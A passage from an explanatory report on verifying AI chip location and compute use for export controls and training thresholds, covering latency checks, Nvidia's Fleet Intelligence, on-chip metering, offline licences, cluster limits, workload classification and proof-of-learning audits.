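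An internet address is even weaker evidence of a chip's location. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300s, which need a licence for export to China, at addresses that databases place in China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), Lava warned that this didn't settle where the chips were, because an operator can route traffic through one country while the hardware sits in another.

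An inspector can count chips, read serial numbers and visit air-gapped rooms, but inspections are slow and expensive, and show only what was there on the day. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* also describes smugglers using non-working replica servers to pass audits while the real chips are elsewhere. An inspector who made every chip sign a fresh random number on the spot would catch the replicas, so physical and cryptographic checks work better together.

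A sworn statement from the owner about where the chips are costs almost nothing. If the chips turn up elsewhere, prosecutors can charge the owner with making a false statement. That risk should worry a large cloud company but would hardly worry a shell company.

In the longer term, physicists may be able to verify a position without trusting the equipment there. In November 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported a test in which two stations 195 metres apart used entangled photons, pairs of light particles with linked properties, to confirm the position of a device between them. Someone faking a position cannot copy a photon's information for accomplices without disturbing it, and the stations detect the disturbance. One of the physicists said practical use was more than a decade away, according to Help Net Security's *Quantum position verification could lock remote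 hackers out, NIST shows* (2026). Even then, the method would prove only that some device was at the spot, and the verifier would still have to establish which chip it was.

### What it would cost

Delay checks are cheap because landmarks are ordinary servers and each one can test many chips. Brass and Aarne estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough to show that chips are outside restricted countries. A few would be enough for each distant region, such as South America or Africa, but East Asia and Eastern Europe would need more. They very tentatively estimate that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Forty servers would cost $300,000 to $900,000 over three years, which fits their overall estimate of less than $1 million for several years.

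Higher precision costs more. Using 450 landmarks, as the American test did, would cost roughly $3.4 million to $10.1 million over three years at the same prices. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) similarly puts the number needed for good accuracy worldwide at fewer than 500. These sums are still small compared with a trade in which a single reported shipment was worth more than $100 million. They leave out the software on the chips and the salaries of the people who would follow up suspicious results. Leaving out the salaries is more serious because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, is already short of staff.

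Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared the options in 2026 and found that pings and physical inspections were the two best methods, with pings the more cost-effective. It concluded that the best system would probably use pings for most chips, with a small number of inspections. The two methods offset each other's weaknesses, since pings can cover a whole fleet every day and inspectors can go to the sites that pings fail to clear.

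*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have already demonstrated the technique on Nvidia H100s. Brass and Aarne had expected this to be possible because the chips already contain security processors. The demonstration shows that the technique is feasible, but a larger trial would be needed to measure how often it fails chips that are where their owners say they are and passes chips that are not.

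### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The largest deployment so far is Nvidia's own. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that in December 2025 the company was privately demonstrating software that estimated a chip's location from communication delays to Nvidia-run servers. The estimate was accurate enough to identify the country, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Nvidia Develops Location-Tracking Tech to Combat AI Chip Smuggling* (2025). Nvidia presented the software mainly as a way for operators to monitor the health of their machines. It was optional, and Nvidia stressed that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors. China's cybersecurity regulator had already questioned the company about such features.

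The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. The operator installs an agent, a small program whose source code is public, on each server. The agent reads data such as temperature, power use and errors, and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. The agent can't change any settings. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the service also runs attestation daily or on demand. The service supports Hopper chips such as the H100, but without attestation.

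According to Nvidia's description of the released service, operators can view their chips by "compute zone", a group of servers enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. The description doesn't mention timing replies, so it is unclear whether the location in a Fleet Intelligence report is measured or is a label that the operator chose.

That question became more important in November 2026. Nvidia began to require cloud companies in South-East Asia to enrol if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, the week its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress, Nvidia said it would also require some overseas "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, to use the tool so that BIS could audit the identity and location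 of their chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

CNAS estimates that about 100,000 controlled GPUs were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million, according to AI Frontiers. The chips that Fleet Intelligence covers are mostly not these smuggled ones, since until recently their operators had volunteered. Nvidia did not say when the new requirement starts or how an audit would check location, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. Nvidia has not announced penalties either, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

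An agent that the operator installs can still provide useful evidence. With attestation, it can show that a particular genuine chip was running official firmware and signed a fresh challenge on a given day. If 2,000 chips responded yesterday and only 1,700 respond today, the auditor knows which 300 to ask about. An honest operator also gets an inventory that would be tedious to compile by hand.

The Fleet Intelligence agent runs on a server that the operator controls, so the operator can remove it, leave some machines out, or alter it to send false data. Attestation protects only what the chip itself signs, so temperatures, zone names and any location the agent works out are only as reliable as the operator. Without attestation, even an H100's identity depends on the operator's honesty. A signed reply that isn't timed could also have been relayed from another country. For Fleet Intelligence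 to verify location, Nvidia's servers would have to time the signed replies themselves, and auditors would have to compare the enrolled chips with sales records to find the missing ones.

Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers, or it might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A Chinese developer can also rent chips in Malaysia without moving them, and every location check would correctly place them in Malaysia.

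## Measuring and capping how much computing is done

A chip in the right place can still do more computing than its owner declares. To enforce a rule such as the 10^26-operation threshold, a regulator needs a meter that records the chip's use. Regulators now rely on developers' own figures. Ansari points out that neither the EU's AI Act, which has a threshold of 10^25 operations, nor the revoked American order came with an independent technical way to check those figures.

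### What a chip can count

A meter could track several quantities, and some follow training compute (the number of operations used to train a model) much more closely than others. The table builds on a RAND list that O'Gara and colleagues adapted.

| Quantity | What raises it | Weakness as a measure of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | Running time | Idle cycles count as much as busy ones |
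| Arithmetic operations | Mostly matrix multiplication | Includes inference and repeated work |
| Memory traffic | Moving weights and training data | Depends on how well the software reuses data |
| Interconnect traffic | Chips sharing a job | Depends on how the operator splits the job |
| Energy | Almost everything the chip does | Energy per operation varies widely |

Counting arithmetic operations matches the thresholds most closely, because they use the same unit. Clock cycles are a cruder measure, but Petrie (2024) prefers them for licensing in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. All AI chips can count cycles, and a chip probably has several clocks that it can compare to detect tampering.

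A chip's cycle count also puts a firm upper limit on how many operations it has done. Suppose chip 4071 from the earlier example is an H100 that ran for 150 trillion cycles in a day. At its peak of 10^15 operations a second, it does about 580,000 operations per cycle, so it can't have done more than 8.6 × 10^19 operations that day. It may have done far fewer, because the cycle count keeps rising while the chip waits for data.

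Energy use is an attractive measure of computing because a meter on the power cable can record it without relying on the chip. Data-centre GPUs also report their own power draw more than once a second, according to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026). *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports that data-centre GPUs have a hardware counter for total energy, which workstation and consumer models lack.

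But energy use is a weak guide to the number of operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* how much undeclared work an operator could hide from a perfect power meter. On an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, energy per operation ranged from 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit multiplication of zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit multiplication of nonzero numbers. The number format alone made a 13.5-fold difference.

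Suppose the verifier has confirmed that the declared work ran in a 16-bit format. It could then have cost anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending mainly on the numbers multiplied. An operator who runs it at the cheap end can spend the difference on hidden work, and the total will still look like an honest run. The most that the operator can hide, as a share of the chip's capacity, is

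β = min[ h(r₂ − r₁)/r₃ + b, (1 − h)γ ]

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity used by the declared work, r₁ and r₂ are the 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and r₃ is the energy used by a hidden operation, which can be as low as 0.51 picojoules. b, about 0.26, allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The A100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so γ is 2. The expression before the comma is the energy limit, and the one after it is the limit set by the time left on the chip. When h is 0.42, both are 1.16, so the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could have done in the declared format.

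That figure is deliberately pessimistic, since multiplying zeros achieves nothing useful. When the researchers tried the deception on a real A100, they hid up to 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% once they assumed that the verifier could rerun the declared work under the same conditions, that the hidden work was real language-model computation, and that the idle power was better known. The rerun helps only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet establish. Electrical measurements may be more useful for recognising the kind of work, which Kimpson (2026) tested separately in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

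### From chip-hours to 10^26 operations

A regulator who knows only how long the chips ran has to estimate the number of operations. Using the earlier figures of 10^15 operations a second at peak and 40% utilisation (the share of that peak achieved in practice), an H100 does 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A job of 10^26 operations therefore takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, which is 29 days on 100,000 chips.

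The result is sensitive to both assumptions. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an H100 can do 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit integers. This is about twice its 16-bit speed.

| Format and utilisation | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Days on 100,000 chips | Operations in 69 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 30% | 93 million | 39 | 0.75 × 10^26 |
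| 16-bit, 40% | 69 million | 29 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 16-bit, 50% | 56 million | 23 | 1.25 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit, 40% | 35 million | 15 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit, 50% | 28 million | 12 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

An A100 chip's peak speed depends on the number format, ranging from 19.5 trillion operations a second in the slowest 32-bit mode to 624 trillion in 8-bit. If the regulator assumes 16-bit work at 40% of peak speed and the developer manages 8-bit work at 50%, the true total is two and a half times the estimate. The American order counted integer and floating-point operations alike, so low-precision work would have reached the threshold sooner. A good meter would therefore count operations in each format separately.

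A cautious regulator could count every chip-hour as if the chip had run at its full 16-bit speed. An honest developer whose chips run at 40% of that speed would then appear to cross the 10^26 threshold after only 4 × 10^25 operations, and would have good reason to want a meter that counts actual operations.

### A usage report, field by field

The verifier needs to know which chip a reading came from, what period it covers and whether anything is missing. Chip 4071's signed record for 12 March could look like this:

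| Field | Example | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | 4071 | Work credited to a different chip |
| Interval | Midnight to midnight, 12 March | Overlapping or missing periods |
| Clock cycles at start and end | 9,000 trillion; 9,150 trillion | Unreported running time |
| 16-bit operations at start and end | 2.0736 × 10^21; 2.1082 × 10^21 | Wrong guesses about utilisation |
| Sequence number | 61 | Missing or repeated reports |
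| Signature | Computed with the chip's private key | Changes on the way to the verifier |

Subtracting the start values from the end values gives 150 trillion cycles and about 3.5 × 10^19 operations for the day, which is 40% of the chip's maximum. The verifier can also check the two counters against each other. The chip can do at most 580,000 16-bit operations per cycle, so a higher ratio would mean that at least one counter was wrong.

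The chip's own clock may be wrong, or the operator may have changed it. To avoid relying on that clock, the verifier can send the chip a fresh random number at midnight, as in attestation, and ask for a signed report that includes the number. If the report comes back within a minute, its totals date from that minute.

The chip must also keep its totals when it loses power. O'Gara and colleagues describe monotonic counters, which can only go up and keep their value when the chip is off. Flash memory is too slow to record every operation and would wear out, so the chip could save its totals once an hour and use a capacitor, which stores a little charge, to save them again when the power fails. A cheaper version would omit the capacitor and add a fixed amount to the totals at every start-up. With hourly saving, that amount would have to be at least an hour's work, about 6 trillion cycles, so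 that an operator would gain nothing by cutting the power.

### Adding the reports up

Suppose the verifier receives reports 61 and 63 from chip 4071, but not report 62. If report 63 starts at 9,300 trillion cycles, the chip ran for 150 trillion cycles during the missing day. The operator has hidden some detail about that day but hasn't reduced the total. If a report starts at a lower count than the previous one ended on, the counter has failed or someone has reset it. Two different reports with the same chip identity and sequence number suggest that a second device has a copy of the key.

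A chip that stops reporting is a bigger problem. The verifier could assume that it ran at full speed the whole time. On that assumption, a thousand H100s that stopped reporting could do 2.6 × 10^24 16-bit operations in 30 days, a small part of 10^26, but 40,000 could do all of it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a similar calculation for a whole data centre, called compute accounting. The verifier adds up the uses that the operator has declared and proved, and compares the total with what all the chips could have done. If too little capacity is left over for a forbidden training run, the operator passes. But chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a developer might honestly declare 10^25 operations for a run in which the chips did 1.5 × 10^25. The rules would have to specify which figure counts, or a cheater could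 pass off hidden work as repeated calculations.

A threshold such as 10^26 operations applies to one model, but a chip's meter counts all the work the chip does. To make it possible to calculate a model's total, each chip can attach a record to the results it passes on. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls this record a receipt. If the receipt held only a running total, some work would be counted twice. For example, chip A might do 2,000 operations and send the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and returns it with a total of 3,000. If A then added that total to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000, although the two chips did only 3,000.

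*Technical Options* solves this by having every chip keep a list of sources. A's list would contain 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. When new data arrives, the chip keeps the higher figure for each source, and it adds up the list only at the end. Each entry takes 28 bytes, so a list covering a million chips would take about 30 MB, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips normally exchange. A finished model would leave the cluster with a signed certificate containing the list. A component on the chip's data path, such as one linked to a guarantee processor, would do the counting.

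Developers could still try to bring in the results of an earlier run disguised as ordinary training data. The paper suggests hashing all incoming data and requiring an auditor to confirm where it came from, or else delaying its use. It estimates that a developer limited to 10^26 operations per run, with a three-month delay between runs, would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 in stages. The method also misses work that leaves no trace in the final model, such as failed and discarded attempts to generate training examples.

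### Existing counters and security blocks

All these checks assume that the operator can't alter the counters. An H100 already counts floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic on its links, according to the RAND analysis that Ansari cites. Engineers use these performance counters to find out why a program is slow, so the chip lets users reset them. If an operator resets a counter, the next reading that the chip signs will leave out the work done before the reset. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that whoever controls the host server can also forge or suppress the readings.

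Ansari suggests adapting the existing counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, but considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. He says secure on-chip metering still needs research. Even after chip makers develop it, an estimated four more years would pass before enough chips included it.

James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes placing thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data. When the chip powers on, the block has an allowance of zero. It generates a random number, which the owner sends to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser returns a signed licence for that number. The block checks the signature, increases its allowance and subtracts one for each operation it permits. When the allowance reaches zero,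 the block stops its part of the chip from working. To use the chip without permission, an owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them.

Ten thousand blocks would use up to 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The paper allows up to 40,000 transistors per block, including the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates at roughly four transistors each. Fitting the blocks into the chip's layout could be harder than their small share of transistors suggests. Each block also has to send its random number out of the chip. The paper estimates about 10 kB of output, although 10,000 blocks with 16-byte numbers would produce 160 kB. Owners of air-gapped data centres may worry that this output channel could leak secrets.

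Performance counters are available now and measure the whole chip, but the operator controls them. Security blocks would be much harder to defeat, but they exist only as a design and would require a new generation of chips. They also don't report usage. Each block tracks only its own allowance and has no private key for signing a reading. The paper suggests that future blocks could keep a signed log, but they would probably have to hold secret keys, which the main design deliberately avoids.

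### Timing the chip's answers

Monfared and colleagues looked for ways to detect that a chip is in use without relying on trusted counters. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which arrives late if the chip is busy with something else. They tested four kinds of puzzle on the H100 and the T4, an older and much smaller Nvidia GPU.

| Puzzle | What it mainly occupies | Result |
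|---|---|---|
| Search for a number with a suitable hash | General processing units and memory | On a T4, a larger language model caused a longer delay, but times also varied by chance |
| Multiply large matrices | Tensor cores, which do most AI arithmetic | On an H100, larger models caused longer delays |
| Calculate a chain of steps, each needing the last | General processing units | On a T4, times were much more regular than for the hash search |
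| Hash random data stored on the chip | Memory | On an H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer if the data was elsewhere |

For the memory puzzle, the verifier first has the operator fill 60 GB of the H100's memory with random data. Then, at unpredictable intervals of up to two minutes, it sends a new random number and asks for a hash that depends on both the number and the stored data. An H100 can read its own memory at about 3 TB a second, but its link to the rest of the server carries only about 128 GB a second, so the answer is noticeably slower if the operator has moved the data off the chip to make room for a model. The verifier could detect a model with 72 billion parameters from this delay because the model didn't fit in memory alongside the data.

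In ten-minute trials, the three puzzles based on computing increased power use and slowed the language models running on the same chip. The memory puzzle had a negligible effect on power use and speed but occupied much of the chip's memory, so it would be most practical for chips that the owner has declared idle.

The puzzles don't count operations, so they can't show whether a training run has exceeded 10^26 operations. An owner could also have an idle chip solve the puzzle meant for a busy chip of the same model, which the researchers accept as a limit of the method. Testing all the chips at once would help, because the owner would then need one idle chip for every busy one. The researchers haven't set a cut-off between normal and suspicious times, or measured how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss real use.

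### From a meter to an offline licence

Offline licensing combines the meter with a signed allowance. In Petrie's 2024 design, the licence is a small file containing the licence number, the device number, the allowance and the regulator's signature. For example, licence 27 might allow chip 4071 to run for 10^15 clock cycles, just under a week of continuous use.

When the chip starts, it checks that the licence's signature is genuine, that the device number on the licence matches its own, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the licence number and begins to count down the allowance. If licence 27 was issued for chip 4071, copying it to another chip fails because the device number doesn't match, and loading it again on chip 4071 fails because the chip has already recorded it. When the allowance runs out, the chip looks for licence 28.

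The licence expires after a set amount of work because a chip without a network connection can count its own cycles more easily than it can determine the date. An owner could exploit this by saving up licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests requiring owners to prove by attestation that they have used their old licences before they receive more. O'Gara and colleagues suggest secure clocks, which would let licences also expire on a given date.

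The chip needs to keep a record of used licences in memory that the owner can't rewrite. Petrie proposes using spare fuses, of which a chip may have only tens or hundreds. With 100 fuses and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days. The chip also loses any unused allowance when someone switches it off, unless it can store the remainder securely.

Slowing the chip down is less disruptive than stopping it. If the chip ran at 10% of normal speed, an owner whose licence arrived late could still save work and serve some users. The 29-day training run in the earlier example would take 290 days at that speed, which would make evasion much less attractive.

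For 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation, one licence per chip would cover about 2.3 × 10^25 operations. A run of 10^26 operations would need five licences per chip, so the regulator would have several chances to stop it. But the licences would also cover inference, so a regulator who wanted to limit only training would need evidence of what the chips were doing.

Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and that existing chips could receive it through a firmware update within a year. The H100 appears to have the necessary features, including protection against loading old firmware. Petrie thought the change would probably be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, because those had to detect a particular kind of work.

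The Intel licences mentioned earlier as a commercial precedent were part of Intel On Demand, a service Intel has since abandoned. They covered accelerators and other features already built into server processors, according to Computing's *Intel introduces pay-as-you-go server chip service*. TechSpot reports that Intel archived the project's public code on 10 November 2025 and no longer plans to support the project. By then Intel had largely stopped mentioning the service in public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*.

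On Demand showed that a chip maker can sell processors whose features depend on a digital licence. Its licences only unlocked extra features, so it was much less restrictive than offline licensing, but cloud companies still refused to pay for features that were already in the chip, according to TechRadar. Buyers would probably object more strongly to a licence they needed to use the chip at all, unless the law required it or it gave them access to chips they couldn't otherwise buy.

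### Should the chip enforce the limit?

The best argument for enforcement on the chip is that it still works after the authorities have lost track of the hardware. A chip that needs regular licences stops when they run out, even in an unknown building with no network connection, where nobody could reliably send it an "off" signal. The 2,400 chips in the Malaysian smuggling case would have run out of allowance after about a week of continuous use, unless the smuggler had stockpiled licences or kept obtaining them under false pretences.

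Enforcement can also reduce how much information owners have to disclose. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a chip that applies an agreed rule locally needs to report less about its activities to a regulator. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents licences as a "pause button" that governments could use to halt large training runs on hardware already in use. This would be useful if a new model turned out to be dangerous and its developer refused to stop.

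An off-switch that relies on signed licences gives great power to whoever holds the signing key. A government could use it against a political opponent or a foreign competitor. A thief with a copy of the key could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy could disable the chips permanently. *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to approve each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips. These measures reduce the danger from a single dishonest official or theft, but more organisations then have to work properly for the chips to keep running.

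Reliability is also a concern, especially with security blocks. If 100,000 chips each contained 10,000 blocks that renewed their licences daily, the cluster would perform a billion checks a day. An error rate of one in a billion would interrupt about one chip a day, which a large cluster could probably tolerate because chips also fail for ordinary reasons. An error rate of one in a million would interrupt about a thousand chips a day and make training almost impossible. Longer licences would reduce the number of checks and give owners more time to deal with a network failure, but would also let a smuggler use stolen chips for longer.

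These drawbacks are easiest to justify for chips sold where the risk of theft or resale is high, which is the first use that O'Gara and colleagues suggest. A large cloud company with a reputation to protect could instead send its regulator signed usage reports, which would provide much of the same information without the risk of a faulty licence server halting the company's work.

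## Telling what work was done, and on how many chips

Usage reports add up to the right total only if none are missing. Suppose a developer trains a model on 30,000 H100s for a little over three months, enough to pass 10^26 operations, and hands over signed reports from 20,000 of them. Every report is genuine, but the total is only 0.67 × 10^26. To notice the gap, the verifier has to know which chips worked together on the job.

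### Which chips worked together

Chips that train a large model exchange data constantly, so anyone who controls the exchange can also control which chips take part. If every chip encrypts what it sends, only chips with the right key can read it, and whoever hands out the keys knows which chips have them. If 256 chips have the key, a 257th on the same network can't read the data. O'Gara and colleagues suggest limiting cluster size this way. Owners also have a reason to want the encryption, because it protects their models from anyone tapping the cables.

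Part of the hardware already exists in the B200 and B300 servers described earlier, which encrypt the links within groups of up to eight GPUs. A membership check would also have to cover the network between servers, and the operator could no longer have sole control of the keys. For chips without the encryption hardware, O'Gara and colleagues mention occasional random challenges in which chips prove their identity, though they expect this to be less secure.

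The two main proposals for limiting the size of a group of chips are a fixed set and an adjustable cap. A fixed set is a pod of chips authorised in advance to communicate at full speed only with one another. Data can leave the pod only slowly. With an adjustable cap, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of any chip that contacts it and stops accepting new partners when it reaches a maximum number. A regulator can raise or lower the maximum with a signed instruction.

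The fixed set is simpler, but chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and there must be a way to replace them that can't be used to add extra ones. The adjustable cap handles repairs better, and a regulator could allow one owner a larger cluster than another. But anyone who forged the regulator's instruction could remove the limit altogether. Designers must also choose which component counts the chips. A chip or network switch can detect only the devices directly connected to it. Cluster-management software tracks the whole cluster, but it runs under the operator's control.

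Limiting the pod's external connection also restricts what kind of work the pod can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside, fast enough for text but too slow for training across several pods. A pod producing 100,000 tokens (fragments of text) a second, at 4 bytes each, would need a connection of about 3 megabits a second. To train a 72-billion-parameter model with other pods in the ordinary way, it would have to send an adjustment for every parameter after every step. At 32 bits each, the adjustments would total 288 GB and take more than eight days to send over the same connection.

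### Training across distant sites

Newer training methods need much less communication between sites. In the DiLoCo method, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging a summary of the changes with the others. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that sites can train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of sites. Using eight sites instead of one is like losing a third of the computing power, and Epoch roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single cluster.

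Sites can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who could join and leave freely. *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that there were about 20 participants, each with eight B200 chips. Each participant exchanged updates only once every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold, from 288 GB to about 2 GB. The model performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model of similar size trained on a conventional cluster.

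The table compares this run with two others conducted over the internet. The operation counts use the standard approximation of six operations per parameter for each training token.

| Run | Parameters | Training text | Operations | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 160 B200s |
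| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | 7 × 10^20 | 48 A100s |

Orion-100B has the most parameters but by far the least training. It was a two-day demonstration that the company behind it stopped because of the cost (Cruz, *Orion-100B*, 2026). Covenant-72B better shows what was possible by early 2026, and its training compute was about 1/200 of the 10^26 threshold.

Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest frontier models. Their computing was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI doubts that their organisers will gather enough chips to catch up this decade. Internet runs are much closer to a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations than to the frontier, and one would reach that threshold around the end of 2027 if the 20-fold growth continued from Covenant-72B.

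A large company or a state trying to get round a limit on cluster size wouldn't need volunteers, because it could connect its own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. With much better links, splitting the work between sites hardly slows training. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 GPUs split between two sites 1,000 km apart, at over 96% of the speed of a single site.

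These results suggest that a generous limit on outside communication would not prevent joint training, but a strict one might. In Google's simulations, training across eight data centres needed 0.84 gigabits a second with the new method and 198 with the old. The 128-chip pod in the earlier example has a connection of only 0.003 gigabits a second. Sending a compressed Covenant-72B update over that connection would take about 80 minutes, and receiving the updates of 19 other participants would take about a day. A limit close to what text inference needs could therefore make joint training very slow. Such a limit would be harder to apply to pods that handle images or video, which legitimately need faster connections.

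If the limit can't be that strict, the verifier has to treat several sites as one possible cluster and add up the work done at all of them. O'Gara and colleagues expect low-communication training to cause the most trouble for cluster limits and for evidence about what a cluster ran. Location checks and licences apply to each chip separately, so they are less affected.

### Telling training from inference

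Once the verifier knows which chips are in the cluster, it can try to find out what kind of work they did. Workload classification does this from outward signs such as power use, without access to the model or data. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples, in this case recordings of chips doing known jobs.

Training and inference leave different traces because training involves extra work. Inference runs only the forward pass, in which the model processes its input. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the model's errors, and an optimiser update, which changes the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same text. Chips that train together also exchange results in characteristic bursts.

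*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed classifying workloads reliably, even when customers disguise them, as an unsolved problem. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, using nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and traffic to and from the server. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs included ordinary training, inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and training that the researchers had disguised.

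The classifier distinguished training from everything else in 98.2% of cases. It was also at least 99% accurate on undisguised work run on GPU models that were missing from its training examples. But for some disguises, it detected only 43% to 87% of training when the evader knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked and the new version had no examples of that disguise.

The results were better for groups of chips, which matter more for large models. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on several GPUs, even when the examples it learned from didn't include the disguise. But the largest group had only eight GPUs, so the method still needs testing on clusters of thousands.

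False alarms would be a practical problem in a large cluster. The classifier labelled about 3% of the half-minute recordings without training as training. If that rate held in a cluster of 10,000 chips that ran only inference, about 300 chips would trigger false alarms at any given time. The verifier could set a stricter cut-off, but would then miss more real training. Classification is therefore most useful for deciding which chips to investigate.

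The readings also pass through software the operator controls, so Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the chip protects and signs the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cable of an H200. The probe took 10 million measurements a second. A classifier using five-second recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on language models absent from its training examples.

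The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, when power briefly drops because the chip spends most of its time moving weights in and out of memory. Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training. They tested the classifier on each disguise after adding examples of the other three to its training data. It detected at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises, and between 48% and 88% for the hardest. Adding a rule to detect the brief drop in power raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%, so even a successful evader would need much more time or many more chips. All the measurements came from one H200, and an inspector would need access to the building to install such a probe.

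Correctly labelling work as training or inference can still mislead the verifier, because training can include inference. Models now often go through reinforcement learning, in which the model does inference to produce many attempted answers, then learns from the best ones. In INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement-learning run that Epoch AI describes, the chips producing answers used four times as much computing as the chips updating the model. A perfect classifier would have labelled about 80% of the run's computing as inference, though all of it served to train a model. A rule that allows only inference would have to specify whether it allows inference done for training, and the verifier would need to know where the answers went.

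### Checking a training record

Detailed records give stronger evidence than outward signs. Shavit's scheme builds such a record from hashed snapshots of the model's weights, together with the training data, code and settings. This kind of record is often called a proof of learning, because someone else can use it to repeat part of the training and check whether they get the claimed result.

Suppose a run has a million steps and the developer commits to a snapshot after every 1,000. After the run, the verifier randomly picks the segment from step 416,000 to step 417,000. The developer brings both snapshots and the data for those steps to a facility that keeps them confidential. The verifier checks their hashes, repeats the 1,000 steps from the first snapshot and compares the result with the second snapshot. If the developer had trained on different data, or for more steps than it declared,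 they would not match.

Besides the weights, the first snapshot has to give the verifier the optimiser's running averages from earlier steps and the random numbers the training program uses to shuffle the data.

Repeating long segments takes a lot of computation. If the run took 29 days on 100,000 chips, one segment of 1,000 steps would take about 42 minutes on the whole cluster, or almost three days on 1,000 chips. Checking 300 of these segments would mean repeating 30% of the training. That falls to 0.03% if the verifier checks 300 single steps instead, but the developer would need a snapshot of every step. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) gives the size of the weights alone as about 810 GB for a model of 405 billion parameters. It suggests keeping only the most recent snapshots, 81 TB for a hundred steps, and recreating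 older ones from occasional long-term copies when the verifier asks for them.

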